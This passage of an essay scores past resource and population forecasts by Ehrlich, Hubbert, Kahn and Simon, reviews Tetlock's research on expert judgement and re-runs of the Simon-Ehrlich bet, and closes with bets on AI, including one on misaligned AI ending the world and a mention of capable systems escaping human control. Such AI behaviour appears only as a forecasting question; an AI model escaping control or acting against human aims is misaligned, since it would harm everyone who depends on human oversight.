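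*The Population Bomb* also told many readers that carbon dioxide might warm the planet, which has since warmed by about a degree. But Ehrlich also discussed cooling from dust and aircraft trails and wrote that nobody could yet predict the overall result. Since he didn't forecast warming, he deserves credit for raising the subject early but not for a correct prediction.

### Hubbert on oil

The oil geologist M. King Hubbert has a better record than Ehrlich or the Paddocks, though how much better depends on which of his numbers one scores. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from the fact that production of a finite resource begins at zero and must end at zero. On a plot of annual output against time, the area under the curve is the total amount ever extracted. An estimate of that total therefore limits how long output can keep rising.

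He estimated that the United States had 150 billion barrels of oil in total, including just over 50 billion already extracted. He found it almost impossible to draw a production curve with that total that did not peak around 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, as much as eight East Texas fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

American oil output peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined for 38 years. Hubbert's more generous estimate gave the 1970 date, while his preferred estimate was five years early, though people usually credit him with predicting the year exactly. He still forecast a reversal while output was climbing, which extrapolating the trend would not have predicted.

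The shale boom then proved the rest of the forecast wrong. According to Deming (2023) in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, annual output fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, passed the old peak in 2018 at 4.0 billion, and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. By the end of 2021, Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels in all, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher estimate.

Deming concludes that the method never had any predictive value, because Hubbert admitted that a production curve can have several peaks. Hubbert gave the example of Illinois, where production reached a second, much higher peak after 1937, when prospectors began using the seismograph. This is a good objection to using one curve to forecast the end of oil, but Hubbert's date was still correct, and planners in 1956 would have gained a lot by believing it. Deming also blames Hubbert's youthful support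 for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run society. A forecaster's politics may explain an error, but they should not affect how the forecast is scored.

Hubbert's admirers also make excuses for him. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* calls his American forecasts "remarkably accurate" and suggests he might argue that he had meant only conventional onshore oil. But his estimate of 150 billion barrels included 20 billion offshore. A better defence is that he counted only oil recoverable with the methods of his day. However, he expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak and did not foresee that they might reverse it.

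The same method did much worse for the world as a whole. Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted that output would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. World output was already 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and reached 34 billion in 2018. He was also too optimistic about nuclear power. He assumed that breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, would be standard practice in the fairly near future, but they still are not.

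### Kahn, Simon and *The Resourceful Earth*

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

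"Very likely" is another verbal claim without a number, so it helps to score the forecasts at several probabilities. If 45 per cent of the forecasts outside computing came true and Kahn and Wiener meant 90 per cent, their average Brier score on those items was 0.45. If they meant 70 per cent, it was 0.31. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. On computers and communications, a 90 per cent reading gives 0.17, which is better than 0.25. Kahn also expected Japan's economy to match America's in size around 2000, but it was about half as large by then. He had assumed that Japan's extraordinary growth of the 1960s would last longer than it did, much as the resource pessimists did with population growth.

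Simon and Kahn edited *The Resourceful Earth* (1984) as a reply to a gloomy report to President Carter. They wrote that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be "less crowded (though more populated), less polluted, more stable ecologically", and less vulnerable to disruptions in resource supply. They were right that food supplies would keep improving. By Reason's figures, the calories available per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. Most raw materials also cost less in 2000 than in 1984, after inflation. The air became less polluted in most rich countries, but not in much of Asia.

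Simon and Kahn did much worse on climate and fisheries. The book's summary reported no signs of unusual and threatening change in the climate, but the 1990s then became the warmest decade yet measured. In 1996 Simon guessed that global warming would be barely worth considering ten years later, but by 2006 an international treaty on emissions was in force. According to the summary, the world fish catch had also returned to its long upward trend. The catch at sea levelled off within a few years at roughly 80 million tonnes, and most of the growth in fish supplies since then has come from farms. Simon and Kahn's forecast of a rising catch was wrong, as was Ehrlich's forecast of a dead sea.

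Species loss is harder to score. Simon and Kahn saw no good evidence that large numbers of species would soon disappear. Reason collects some pessimistic forecasts. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 to 80 per cent of animal species to be extinct by 1995, and in 1979 the biologist Norman Myers suggested that the world could lose a quarter of all species by 2000. Both forecasts were far too high. Reason also cites a recent study by University of Arizona ecologists, which found that extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago.

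The optimists were closer to the truth about how many species had died out by 2000. But a species can dwindle for decades before it dies out, and biologists have not yet described most species. The forecast of a world "more stable ecologically" looks wrong on better-measured quantities such as forest clearance, which averaged about 16 million hectares a year during the 1990s.

Simon and Kahn were also too pessimistic about solar energy. Their summary described it (they included wind) as too dilute to compete for much of humanity's energy needs. Solar panels now supply some of the cheapest electricity in the world.

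The boldest claim on either side came from Simon, who wrote in 1995 that people already had the technology to feed, clothe and supply energy "to an ever-growing population for ...". Arithmetic is enough to test this claim. If the 1995 population of 5.7 billion grew by 1 per cent a year, it would outweigh the Earth in about 3,100 years. Simon didn't state a growth rate, so a defender could assume one too small to notice, but the claim would then be about a nearly constant population.

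Some less famous optimists did better by claiming less. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez replied that Hubbert's estimate of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because of improved techniques and new discoveries. Deming points out that Gonzalez was right, and for the right reasons. But Gonzalez gave no date, and a government that relied on him would have been badly prepared for the decline after 1970.

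### Doomsters and boomsters in Tetlock's study

Each of these people made too few separate forecasts for anyone to tell skill from luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts in the 1980s, gathered about 28,000 from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

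Collins describes the usual design in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible answers, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position, and the expert divided the probability among them. Tetlock compared the answers with those of an imaginary chimpanzee that assigned each outcome a one-third probability, and with simple formulas that extended recent trends. The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the formulas. People who cite the study against expertise rarely mention that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

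The experts were overconfident: in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they gave a 90 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. The clearest difference he found was in how they thought. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. His examples of hedgehogs included the environmental "doomster", who believes the world is on the edge of apocalypse, and the optimistic "boomster". He described both as infectiously confident in a single idea.

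Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that moderates on the scale from optimist to pessimist also forecast better than extremists, and that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own fields. Extreme hedgehogs erred in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts greatly improved accuracy. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs.

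These results count against both confident doomsters and confident boomsters. But Tetlock asked mostly about politics and economics, and most countries change little over a few years, which favours people who expect little change. The moderates' success on such questions is weak evidence of how well they would forecast a rare catastrophe.

"Long-term" in the 2005 results usually meant three to five years, and the experts were only slightly less accurate on those questions than on short-term ones. Based on the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on long-term ones.

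Tetlock had also asked a few people to look 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Averaged over 5, 10 and 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors on both subjects grew as forecasts looked further ahead, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

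Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study. Everyone overestimated the risk of proliferation, but the specialists did so less than the others. On borders, the forecasts were too low on average. The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. The study still shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. It gives no reason to assume that a specialist who warns of a danger is raising a false alarm.

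### How forecasters explain their misses

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their failed forecasts, and LeCompte lists seven defences. Some experts said that an unlikely shock had intervened, that they had nearly been right, or that only the date was wrong. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was safer to err in that direction. Any of these defences may be true in a given case, but the experts used them selectively. Collins notes that people who said they had nearly been right almost never allowed their rivals the same excuse.

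Hedgehogs also learned more from success than from failure. They moved their beliefs by 80 per cent of the amount that probability theory required when events matched their forecasts, but by 19 per cent when events contradicted them. Foxes moved theirs by about 60 per cent in both cases.

Ehrlich's explanations follow the same pattern. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) held that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* was "even more important today than it was forty years ago", a version of the claim to have been right too early. His supporters add that the Green Revolution only postponed the famines. Norman Borlaug, a leader of that campaign, lends them support, since he called it a temporary reprieve in his Nobel lecture, as Kovarik recounts. But the forecast was about the 1970s, so it is still an event miss when the reprieve has lasted half a century.

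In a 2004 interview, Ehrlich said he felt "little embarrassment". He pointed out that 58 academies of science had voiced the same concern about population and that 600 million people were very hungry, though he had forecast deaths, not just hunger. He conceded that he would have lost the bet about England, but added that the country was having all kinds of problems, "just like everybody else". The journalist Dan Gardner complained that Ehrlich also took credit for foreseeing AIDS, when he had forecast epidemics among overcrowded and starving people.

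The Ehrlichs had a stronger defense of the book's scenarios, which critics quoted as failed predictions although the Ehrlichs had labelled them as stories. But the famine forecast on the opening page was not one of these scenarios.

We can test any such defence by granting it to the other side as well. If Ehrlich's famine may still come, then so may the rising fish catch that Simon and Kahn forecast, and no forecast could ever be judged wrong.

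### Scoring people who make AI forecasts

The Brier score is of little use for forecasts of extinction. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger's 10 per cent will score 0.01, and a sceptic who said 1 per cent will score 0.0001. The difference is about 0.01, so the score on one ordinary question about next year's AI systems could easily outweigh it.

More useful questions for scoring people in the AI debate include what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and how many people AI-related accidents will kill. The questions should cover both what sceptics said machines would fail to do and what worried people said machines would achieve. Scorers should apply the same range of assumed probabilities to verbal claims, because a researcher who wrote in 2025 that something was "coming soon" may have meant a probability of 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

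A good record on one question may not carry over to another. Hubbert used the same method to forecast American and world oil production, but succeeded only with American production. Tetlock's specialists had an advantage on questions about nuclear weapons but not on questions about borders. Someone who correctly forecast how fast AI would improve deserves attention when they forecast how fast it will improve next. Whether very capable systems would escape human control is a separate question, and no one on either side has a record on it yet.

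### The two records side by side

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Outcome | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pessimists** | | | | |
| Jevons (1865) | British coal use can't keep growing at 3.5% a year | Within a century | Growth slowed; output peaked in 1913 | Mechanism: oil and gas replaced much of the coal |
| Hubbert (1956) | US oil output peaks | About 1965, or 1970 on a higher estimate | Peaked in 1970; new record in 2018 | Timing, by five years, on the preferred estimate; mechanism, because the total was too low |
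| Hubbert (1956) | World oil output peaks at 12.5 billion barrels a year | About 2000 | 34 billion barrels in 2018 | Event |
| The Paddocks (1967) | Famine across much of the poor world | 1975 | Regional famines, with a few million deaths in the decade | Event, at the scale forecast; mechanism |
| Ehrlich (1968) | Hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises | 1970s | A few million famine deaths; death rate fell | Event |
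| Ehrlich (1970) | All important sea animals extinct | 1980 | They survived, though overfishing grew | Event |
| Ehrlich (1971) | Even odds that England will not exist | 2000 | England exists | Event; Brier score 0.25 |
| **Optimists** | | | | |
| Gonzalez (1957) | US oil total will exceed 150–200 billion barrels | Not stated | 239 billion by 2021 | None, but no date to test |
| Kahn and Wiener (1967) | 100 innovations "very likely" | 2000 | About 80% right in computing and communications, under half elsewhere | Event or timing, depending on the item |
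| Kahn (1970) | Japan's economy draws level with America's | About 2000 | About half the size | Event |
| Simon and Kahn (1984) | World less vulnerable to shortages | 2000 | More food per person; most raw materials cheaper | None on food and prices |
| Simon and Kahn (1984) | Fish catch keeps rising | Not stated; 2000 assumed | Catch at sea levelled off within a few years | Event |
| Simon and Kahn (1984) | World "more stable ecologically" | 2000 | Heavy forest loss; few recorded extinctions | Event, though the wording is vague |
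| Simon (1995) | Supplies for an ever-growing population | 7 billion years | Not due; impossible at any noticeable growth rate | Event, on the arithmetic alone |
| Simon (1996) | Global warming barely worth considering | 2006 | Emissions treaty in force; warming continued | Event |

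## Choosing an indicator and designing a bet

Someone who scores old forecasts has to decide what counts as success, often decades later. In a bet, the two sides agree on that beforehand, and each has a reason to reject a measure that favours the other. Ehrlich had remarked that he would take even money on the end of England. In reply, Simon said he was willing to take that bet, but he thought it more realistic to stake $10,000 that raw materials free of government control would not cost more in the long run. His opponent could choose any such material and any date more than a year away.

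### The terms and the payment

Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 on 29 September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If they cost less, the three would pay him the difference. They had agreed to Simon's original stake of $10,000, but he cut it to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered, not the amount. They complained about the cut, although Human Progress' *Luck or insight* points out that it saved them more than $5,000.

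The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a sheet of metal prices and a cheque for $576.07.

That sum reflects a 36 per cent fall in the real price of the metals, though it could be misread as a 58 per cent fall. According to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), the basket cost $1,003.93 in 1990, almost exactly what it had cost in 1980. Consumer prices had risen by a little under 58 per cent, so a basket that kept up with them would have cost nearly $1,580. The $576 is the difference between those two prices, in 1990 dollars. Dividing $1,004 by $1,580 gives 0.64, so the metals kept about 64 per cent of their real 1980 value.

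The price changes for the individual metals fit the smaller fall. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) puts the drop at more than 60 per cent for tin and tungsten and about 20 per cent for copper, while nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper. Most of Simon's winnings therefore came from tin and tungsten, and tin had lost the support of a producers' cartel in 1985. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have counted in Ehrlich's favour.

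### Unequal risks

Simon could lose more than Ehrlich's group could. A price can't fall below zero, so the group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 dollars, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. He would have owed $1,000 if the basket's real price had doubled and $3,000 if it had quadrupled. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which someone sells an asset they don't own and profits if its price falls.

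This affects what each side revealed by accepting. Suppose an investor in Simon's position saw a 70 per cent chance that the basket would lose 30 per cent of its value and a 30 per cent chance that it would double. The expected result is 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $1,000, a loss of $90. The investor should refuse the bet, even though a fall seems much more likely than a rise. By the same arithmetic, someone in Ehrlich's position could sensibly accept while thinking that prices would probably fall. So accepting the bet showed a stronger belief on Simon's part than on Ehrlich's.

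Simon also took an avoidable risk by letting Ehrlich choose as few materials as he liked. Emmett and Grabowski, quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), argue that Simon should have proposed a basket of as many resources as possible. Chance events that affect single metals tend to cancel out in a large basket, leaving the general trend he believed in.

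### Running the bet again in other decades

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, using equal dollar amounts of the same five metals and comparing real prices at the start and end. Ehrlich's side would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods and Simon's 38.4 per cent. The decade the two men actually used was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

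Other people have re-run the bet with different methods and reached different results:

| Re-run | Measure | Periods | Simon's side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Price after inflation | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Price after inflation | 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | 40.5% |
| McClintick and Emmett (2005) | Price after inflation | Ten separate decades | 5 of 10 |
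| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated prices | Repeated ten-year bets | 37% |
| Human Progress | Hours of labour | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | 54.2% |
| Human Progress | Hours of labour, war years removed | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |

The 99 periods overlap, so they provide less evidence than 99 independent periods would. The decade from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with the decade from 1981 to 1991, so the same side will usually win both. A jump in prices during a single year falls inside ten periods and can decide many of them. Only ten decades or four 25-year periods fit between 1900 and 2008 without overlapping.

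Ehrlich's majority is weak evidence that his side had the advantage, because the price record contains much closer to ten independent bets' worth of information than 99. Six wins in ten would be hardly any evidence, since a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times in about 38 per cent of attempts. If there were 99 independent bets, 61 wins would be good evidence, because the chance of getting at least that many heads in 99 tosses is between 1 and 2 per cent. The simulation has the same problem, because Emmett and Grabowski had only one century of prices on which to model it.

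Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky and that his win is no reason to oppose environmental regulation. They are right that the outcome of one decade isn't enough to justify such opposition. But their result gives little support to the resource pessimists either. They count any rise in the basket's real price as a win for Ehrlich, even 1 per cent, whereas he expected growing scarcity to drive prices up steeply. His side's average gain was 12.8 per cent over ten years, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

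### Three defences of Simon

Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy argue in *Luck or insight* that the price of a metal means little until we compare it with what people earn. They divide the price by an hourly wage to get the time someone must work to buy the metal. If a piece of copper costs $1 and a worker earns $10 an hour, the worker can buy it with six minutes of work. If the price then rises to $1.10 and the wage to $12, it takes five and a half minutes, so the copper has become more affordable despite its higher price. On this measure, Simon's side wins a narrow majority of ten-year periods.

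Hours of labour are a good measure of what people can afford, which Simon cared about most, but a poorer measure of whether metals are becoming scarce. When wages rise because factories and offices become more productive, anything whose real price stays the same will take fewer hours of work to buy, even if miners have found nothing new. Choosing this measure therefore favours Simon's side from the start. Even so, his side won only 54.2 per cent of the ten-year bets, although the hours of blue-collar work needed to buy the basket fell by 87 per cent between 1900 and 2019. Booms and slumps can easily hide even a very strong trend over a single decade.

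Pooley and Tupy's figure of 69.9 per cent is less convincing. The original contract would have been void if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990, so they removed the years of both world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. The War on Terror overlapped with the boom in metal prices that accompanied China's industrialisation, so removing those years probably excludes many of the periods that Ehrlich's side won. The United States has not formally declared war since the 1940s, so two bettors could easily have disagreed about whether such a contract was void.

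Long-run prices give Simon's defenders a better argument. Our World in Data found that real prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly constant level since 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, used an index of 42 commodities compiled by the economist David Jacks. The index was lower in 2024 than in 1980, and of Ehrlich's five metals only copper and chromium cost more. But Kirchner also reports that Jacks finds a modest upward trend since 1950. Level prices are enough to support what Simon offered to bet, that raw materials would not cost more in the long run, but not his larger claim that shortages eventually leave people with cheaper materials than before.

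Simon's offer of a rematch shows how much the outcome of a bet can depend on its end date. In 1990 he proposed a larger bet, again on any resources and any future date, and Ehrlich declined. Ehrlich would have lost again over ten years with the same metals, according to a calculation by the economist Mark Perry that Kiel and colleagues cite. But Aid Thoughts' *All bets are off* quotes a later report in *The Economist* that all five had become more expensive since Simon made the offer, so Ehrlich could have won by asking for twenty years.

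Lawn (2010) argued in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not their absolute scarcity, and that both Simon and Ehrlich had misunderstood this. They compared the prices of metals with those of consumer goods in general. If metals, fuels and farmland all became scarcer together, consumer goods would become more expensive along with the metals, and the ratio might hardly change. This is a good reason not to treat the bet as a measurement of what is left in the ground. However, if all resources had been getting scarcer at once, an hour's work should have bought less and less, and over the century it bought much more.

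### The fifteen bets Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider made Simon a counteroffer, proposing to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends getting worse between 1994 and 2004. Five concerned the air: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and lower-atmosphere ozone, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. Five were declines in the amount per person of fertile cropland, agricultural soil, rice and wheat, ocean fish, and firewood in developing countries. The other five were less virgin tropical forest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

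Simon refused all of them. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents had offered to bet on the state of the track or the weather. He wanted to bet on how people fared, and he suggested life expectancy, illness, food supplies, fish consumption (including farmed fish), and deaths from skin cancer.

According to economist Bryan Caplan's summary of *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) in his Bet On It post *Truth Serum*, Simon would have lost 11 of the 15 bets by 2004 and won one, with three too uncertain to call. If the undecided bets had paid nothing, he would have owed $10,000. The Ehrlichs later wrote that they had hoped to make him give $10,000 to $15,000 to environmental charities (quoted in Econlib, 2008), so they had judged their chances well.

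When Desrochers and colleagues then extended the comparison to the latest data they could find, Simon's losses fell to nine and his wins rose to three. For example, AIDS deaths had risen as Ehrlich and Schneider forecast, but later fell steeply.

They also checked the measures Simon preferred, and he would have won on nearly all of them. Life expectancy rose by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, to 68.7, and had reached 72.6 by 2018. The average person ate 7 per cent more fish in 2004 than in 1994, because fish farms more than made up for the smaller ocean catch per person. Simon would have lost only on skin cancer, because rates rose slightly.

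Simon had other reasons for refusing. He thought government policy could cause environmental damage or prevent people from repairing it, and in 1980 he had excluded materials that governments controlled. He also expected pollution to rise while a country was getting richer and fall once its people could afford to clean up. On that view, more sulphur dioxide over Asia in 2004 would be a sign of economic progress. This defence is reasonable for sulphur dioxide, which rich countries have greatly reduced, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, even after emissions fall.

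### Finding a measure the two sides disagree about

Each side had picked indicators that its own theory predicted, but the other side's theory often predicted them too. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on cropland per person because the population was growing. But Simon also expected farmers to need less land for each person, because their yields would rise. If both sides give an outcome a 99 per cent chance, its happening doesn't show which side is right. The same is true of Simon's measures unless Ehrlich expected people to be living shorter lives by 2004. He could believe in an environmental disaster later in the century without expecting that.

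The five metals were a better choice in this respect, because Simon and Ehrlich made opposite predictions beforehand. Simon expected their prices to fall, and Ehrlich expected them to rise. But ten years of prices contained too much noise, and metals were not Ehrlich's main concern. Donella Meadows reported that after losing, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise eventually, but he was more worried about the planet's ability to absorb human damage.

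Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of Ehrlich's, argues that the 1995 list corrected the mistake of 1980. Clean air, a stable climate and biodiversity are public goods, which nobody can buy or sell, so a shortage of them doesn't raise prices and reward people for finding a remedy. Ehrlich admitted to this friend that in 1980 he hadn't known enough economics to see how markets could lower metal prices. The argument about public goods is sound, and it explains why Simon's success with metals doesn't automatically apply to the climate. But it doesn't follow that Ehrlich "won", as the article puts it, because a rise in carbon dioxide may cause harm, but measuring the rise doesn't show how much.

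Human welfare, the indicator Simon chose, has the opposite weakness. Life expectancy can keep rising while a danger builds up, and someone who accepts no other evidence will not notice the danger until people are dying.

Ehrlich and Simon could have bet on the link between the environmental change and the harm. The original list, which Econlib reprinted in 2008, gave a reason for each trend, and the first was that rapid warming could bring more droughts and floods. They could have bet on how many people would die in droughts and floods, or on how much of the harvest farmers would lose in hot years. They seem to have actually disagreed about this, and they would have learned something from either result.

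### The same oil price, two winners

Optimists have also lost resource bets. In 1996 Simon bet $1,000 with David South, a professor of forestry, that timber would become cheaper after inflation over the next five years. The price rose, and Simon paid in 1997 because he no longer expected it to fall back in time. In October 2000 another economist, Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi, bet South $1,000 that oil would fall from about $30 a barrel to $25 by 2010, after inflation. In January 2010 oil cost about $81 a barrel, and Madjd-Sadjadi paid South $1,242, the original stake adjusted for inflation.

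Five years after South made that bet, the journalist John Tierney took the optimists' side against Matt Simmons, an oil analyst who believed world production was near its peak. According to Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?*, Simmons bet $5,000 that oil would reach $200 a barrel in 2010. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* adds that the bet was on the average price for the year, in 2005 dollars. Oil averaged about $80, and Tierney won.

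Tierney and Madjd-Sadjadi were both optimists, but at 2010 oil prices Tierney won and Madjd-Sadjadi lost. Tierney needed a price below $200, while Madjd-Sadjadi needed $25 or less. Someone told only that "the optimist won the oil bet" would learn almost nothing about oil. A bet tests whether a quantity passes a particular threshold by a particular date, and people on the same side of a debate can disagree widely about where that threshold lies.

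Refused bets are even weaker evidence. In 1997 the economist David Henderson offered Paul Krugman a ten-year bet on the prices of any five natural resources Krugman chose, and he later repeated the offer for $10,000, as Henderson recalls. Krugman didn't accept. If he had accepted in 1997 and chosen Ehrlich's metals, he would almost certainly have won, because the bet would have ended during the Chinese boom.

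Losers also tend to keep their opinions. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that at least one of the next few years would be the hottest on record, and he won within six months. His opponent, the meteorologist Hugh Ellsaesser, told Meadows that Hansen had "lucked out" and that losing hadn't changed his own opinion. Ellsaesser could have been right about the luck, since one hot year is weak evidence of a trend. But neither he nor Ehrlich had said before betting that he would give a loss so little weight.

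### Betting on the end of the world

If a pessimist bets on human extinction and is right, nobody will be left to pay or collect. The optimist must therefore pay the pessimist up front, and the pessimist must repay the money if the world survives.

Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017, and Caplan published the terms. He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. The bet therefore doesn't cover most of what people mean by an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky would still have to pay if an AI system killed a billion people, or if it took permanent control and left some people alive.

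In financial terms, this is a loan at about 5.5 per cent interest a year, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Caplan wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level, since at 5.5 per cent he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

We can work out how likely doom must be for the borrower to gain. Suppose the borrower could otherwise trade present money for future money at a real rate r. The $200 due in 13 years is then worth $200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³ today, and the borrower has to pay it only if the world survives. If p is the probability of doom, the borrower breaks even when

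100 = (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³

which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2. At a rate of 2 per cent, 1.02 multiplied by itself 13 times is about 1.29, so p is about 35 per cent. A borrower who thinks doom more likely than that gains by the deal, and so does a lender with the same rate who thinks it less likely. The answer depends heavily on the rate. At 4 per cent the borrower breaks even at a 17 per cent chance of doom, and at 5.5 per cent at zero.

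The bet does not show that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 per cent. In a comment under Caplan's post, he wrote that it did not necessarily express a strong view about the odds. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and one on the presidential election, while Caplan had never lost a bet. He had joked about exploiting Caplan's record by getting him to bet on the survival of the world.

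### Objections to the loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same discussion how the bet differed from any other loan, since no loan is repaid if the world ends. His objection is serious, because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 2 per cent should do that instead of borrowing from Caplan at 5.5 per cent, however likely doom may be. The 35 per cent figure applies only to someone who wants to spend more now and can't borrow the money more cheaply elsewhere.

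The pessimist also benefits from the bet only if he spends the money before the predicted catastrophe. If Yudkowsky had put the $100 in a savings account until 2030, it would be useless to him if the world ended, and if the world survived he would have paid a high rate of interest for nothing. But people who expect to die soon may have little they want to buy, or may prefer to spend their time trying to prevent the danger.

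Other commenters worried that Caplan might never receive his $200. One suggested that the risk of default was connected with Yudkowsky's beliefs. There is good reason to expect such a connection in general, because people who think the world will end have little reason to save for a debt due afterwards. Another pointed out that the sum was trivial compared with either man's income over 13 years. A larger stake would show more conviction, but it would also make default more tempting. The lender could ask for a house as security, as in a mortgage.

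One commenter described an older bet with Yudkowsky that separates how dangerous AI is from when it will arrive. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that doesn't share human aims and the world is not destroyed. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that combination below 1 per cent. If he thought there was an even chance that anyone would build such a system during the bettors' lifetimes, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2 per cent. The bet therefore tests something close to the claim in the title of his later book. But it stays open as long as nobody builds the system, and the two could argue indefinitely about whether an AI that left everyone alive shared human aims.

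### Betting on earlier events

The alternative is to bet on something that will be settled while the winner can still collect. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, did this in early 2022. Both thought advanced AI could be very dangerous, but Christiano expected it to arrive through fairly smooth progress and Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems over two days. They bet their reputations as forecasters, not money, on whether an AI system built beforehand could win a gold medal within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent.

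In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the time limits. That was enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Neither system solved the sixth. Christiano had separately given less than a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions.

Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but its Brier score was still poor. At exactly 16 per cent he scores 0.71, and at exactly 8 per cent Christiano scores 0.85, both far worse than a forecast of 50 per cent. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, as did the participants in a forecasting tournament that year. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should move an undecided observer somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view of how quickly AI improves. It is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, which the two had not bet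 on.

If they had wanted to stake money, any price between 8 and 16 per cent would have suited them both. At 12 per cent, Yudkowsky would pay Christiano $12 for a promise of $100 if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky would value that promise at $16 or more and Christiano would value it at $8 or less, so each would expect to gain at least $4. Unlike the loan, this bet doesn't require anyone to prefer money now to money in 2030.

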